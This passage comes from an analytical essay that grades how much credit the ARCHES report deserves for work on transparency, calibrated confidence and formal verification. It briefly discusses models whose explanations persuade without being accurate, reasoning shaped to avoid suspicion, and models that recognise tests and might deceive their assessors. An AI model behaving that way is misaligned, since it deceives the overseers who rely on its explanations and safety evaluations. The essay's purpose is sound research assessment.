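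Choosing the three directions in hindsight further weakens the case for credit. ARCHES has 29 directions, and a reader who looks back will notice the ones that became prominent. Even if only 20% of areas grew, a random list of 29 would contain at least three growing ones about 95% of the time. A proper test would grade all 29, then do the same for a comparable set of topics from 2020 that Critch and Krueger left out. In any case, they sampled their directions from different parts of AI research to avoid missing important considerations, and did not intend the list as a forecast.

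Attempts to score other early writing on AI risk have similar weaknesses. Luke (2026) asked Claude models how accurate several well-known documents from before 2015 look today. He summarized both Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006 essay and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as getting the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. He also asked which claims were clearly false, which guards against counting only the correct ones. But he did not vet the models' assessments, and he chose documents he considered significant, so the exercise does not show how accurate less prominent writing from the same years was.

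Specific predictions are better evidence of foresight than the growth of any field, because fewer of them come true by chance. ARCHES made one when it warned about rewarding persuasive explanations, and OpenAI's 2025 experiment with penalties for suspicious-looking reasoning supports the mechanism behind that warning.

### Showing that a demand can be met

Critch's own account of how technical research helps suggests another way the report could earn credit. He used "governance demand" to mean social and political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid some effect on society as a whole. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction". These demands differ from what customers ask for, because a product can please every buyer and still harm everyone else.

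Critch argued that lawmakers and professional bodies seldom impose a requirement that looks technically impossible. If the necessary method is ten years away, companies can say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody could comply. That excuse is harder to make once researchers have published a method that works, and it becomes less credible when a competitor meets the requirement. Computer scientists can therefore help make a rule feasible years before anyone drafts it. Critch considered this the most important work they could do for existential safety, but he insisted that they must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

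Law can also come before the research. In 2016, European law gave people rights to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a decade later the explanations models produce still don't reliably match how they reached their decisions. Critch wrote only that research often has to come first, so he could accept this exception. It does point to a danger in his scheme, because a law that demands explanations before anyone can check them may reward companies for plausible explanations rather than accurate ones. Partial success in the laboratory could make such a law look reasonable.

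The argument mainly supports crediting the people who build the methods, because a working demonstration removes developers' excuse that a requirement can't be met. ARCHES didn't demonstrate any methods. It could share the credit if it led researchers to take up a problem and a regulator then adopted a requirement because those researchers had shown it to be feasible. Nobody has documented either step for any of the three directions. The second step is not yet possible for calibrated confidence or formal verification, because nobody knows how to produce a well-founded probability, or a proof, that a powerful model is safe.

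ARCHES deserves connection credit for part of the preparation, because for each direction it described what people should be able to demand before a powerful system is released.

### Twelve verdicts

| Direction | Origination | Counterfactual | Anticipation | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None: the tools and the recommendation were older | Not shown: no project is known to have depended on ARCHES | Some: fast growth, and the danger of rewarding persuasion | Some: inspection to find out whether people would survive a release |
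| Calibrated confidence | None: the methods and the recommendation were older | Not shown: later calls for this work cite other sources | Little: no specific forecast has clearly come true | Some: a calibrated probability that a whole system is safe |
| Formal verification | None: it was a stated priority by 2015 | Not shown: later authors cite ARCHES alongside other works | Some: growing demand for formal assessments | Little: earlier agendas had made most of the link |

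"Not shown" is deliberately weaker than "none", because ARCHES may have had an effect that no document records. It was known among leading researchers, and Critch and Krueger had long conversations with people who later shaped funding and research. Someone who thinks ideas in a small community spread mainly by talking could reasonably expect such an effect. But those conversations would have spread the ideas even if Critch and Krueger had never written them up.

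On transparency, Critch deserves more of the credit for anticipation than ARCHES does, because the numerical forecast comes from his later article. The ARCHES warning about persuasive explanations applies Goodhart's law, which was already well known, but that is a less convincing reason to deny the report credit. Someone who knows the law still has to work out which measure will matter, and Critch and Krueger picked explanations before developers had begun training language models to reason at length.

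The case against connection credit for calibrated confidence is stronger. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues had proposed a safety argument that relied on a system's beliefs being well calibrated. No developer is known to have adopted the ARCHES version, and by Ravitch's standard a connection that nobody uses is worth little. It still earns some credit because it was a good idea. Anthropic's risk ratings of "very low" and "low" lack what ARCHES asked for, a number with a track record behind it. One could also argue for more anticipation credit here, because Critch and Krueger suspected that calibrated safety reports would be harder to produce for a system able to deceive its assessors. Models that recognise tests make this more plausible, but it remains untested because nobody has yet produced such reports.

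Formal verification is the only direction for which ARCHES forecasts demand. Critch and Krueger wrote that tools for automatically generating formal assessments of software, and of how it interacts with the real world, would be "in increasing demand" as AI became more powerful. The British government's £59 million programme and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI both support this forecast. But the leading developers have released their models without such assessments, and the British programme has abandoned its original aim. Most of the progress is now in proofs about ordinary code.

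Someone could also dispute the "none" for originating ideas in this direction. The 2018 agenda proposed a secret test suite, while ARCHES proposed withholding formal specifications, a slightly different idea that may have been new. If so, ARCHES would deserve a small credit for an idea that nobody has tried.

A broader objection to the whole table is that it judges each direction separately. Critch and Krueger were trying to show how very different kinds of research might bear on one danger, and they get no credit for that overall picture when each direction is judged separately. Critch also thought the greatest need lay outside these three directions. He wrote in November 2020 that about half of his motivation for the article was the worry that work on one person and one system would not be enough. The report could therefore deserve low marks for these three and high marks for the directions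 about many people and many systems, which companies had less reason to pursue on their own.
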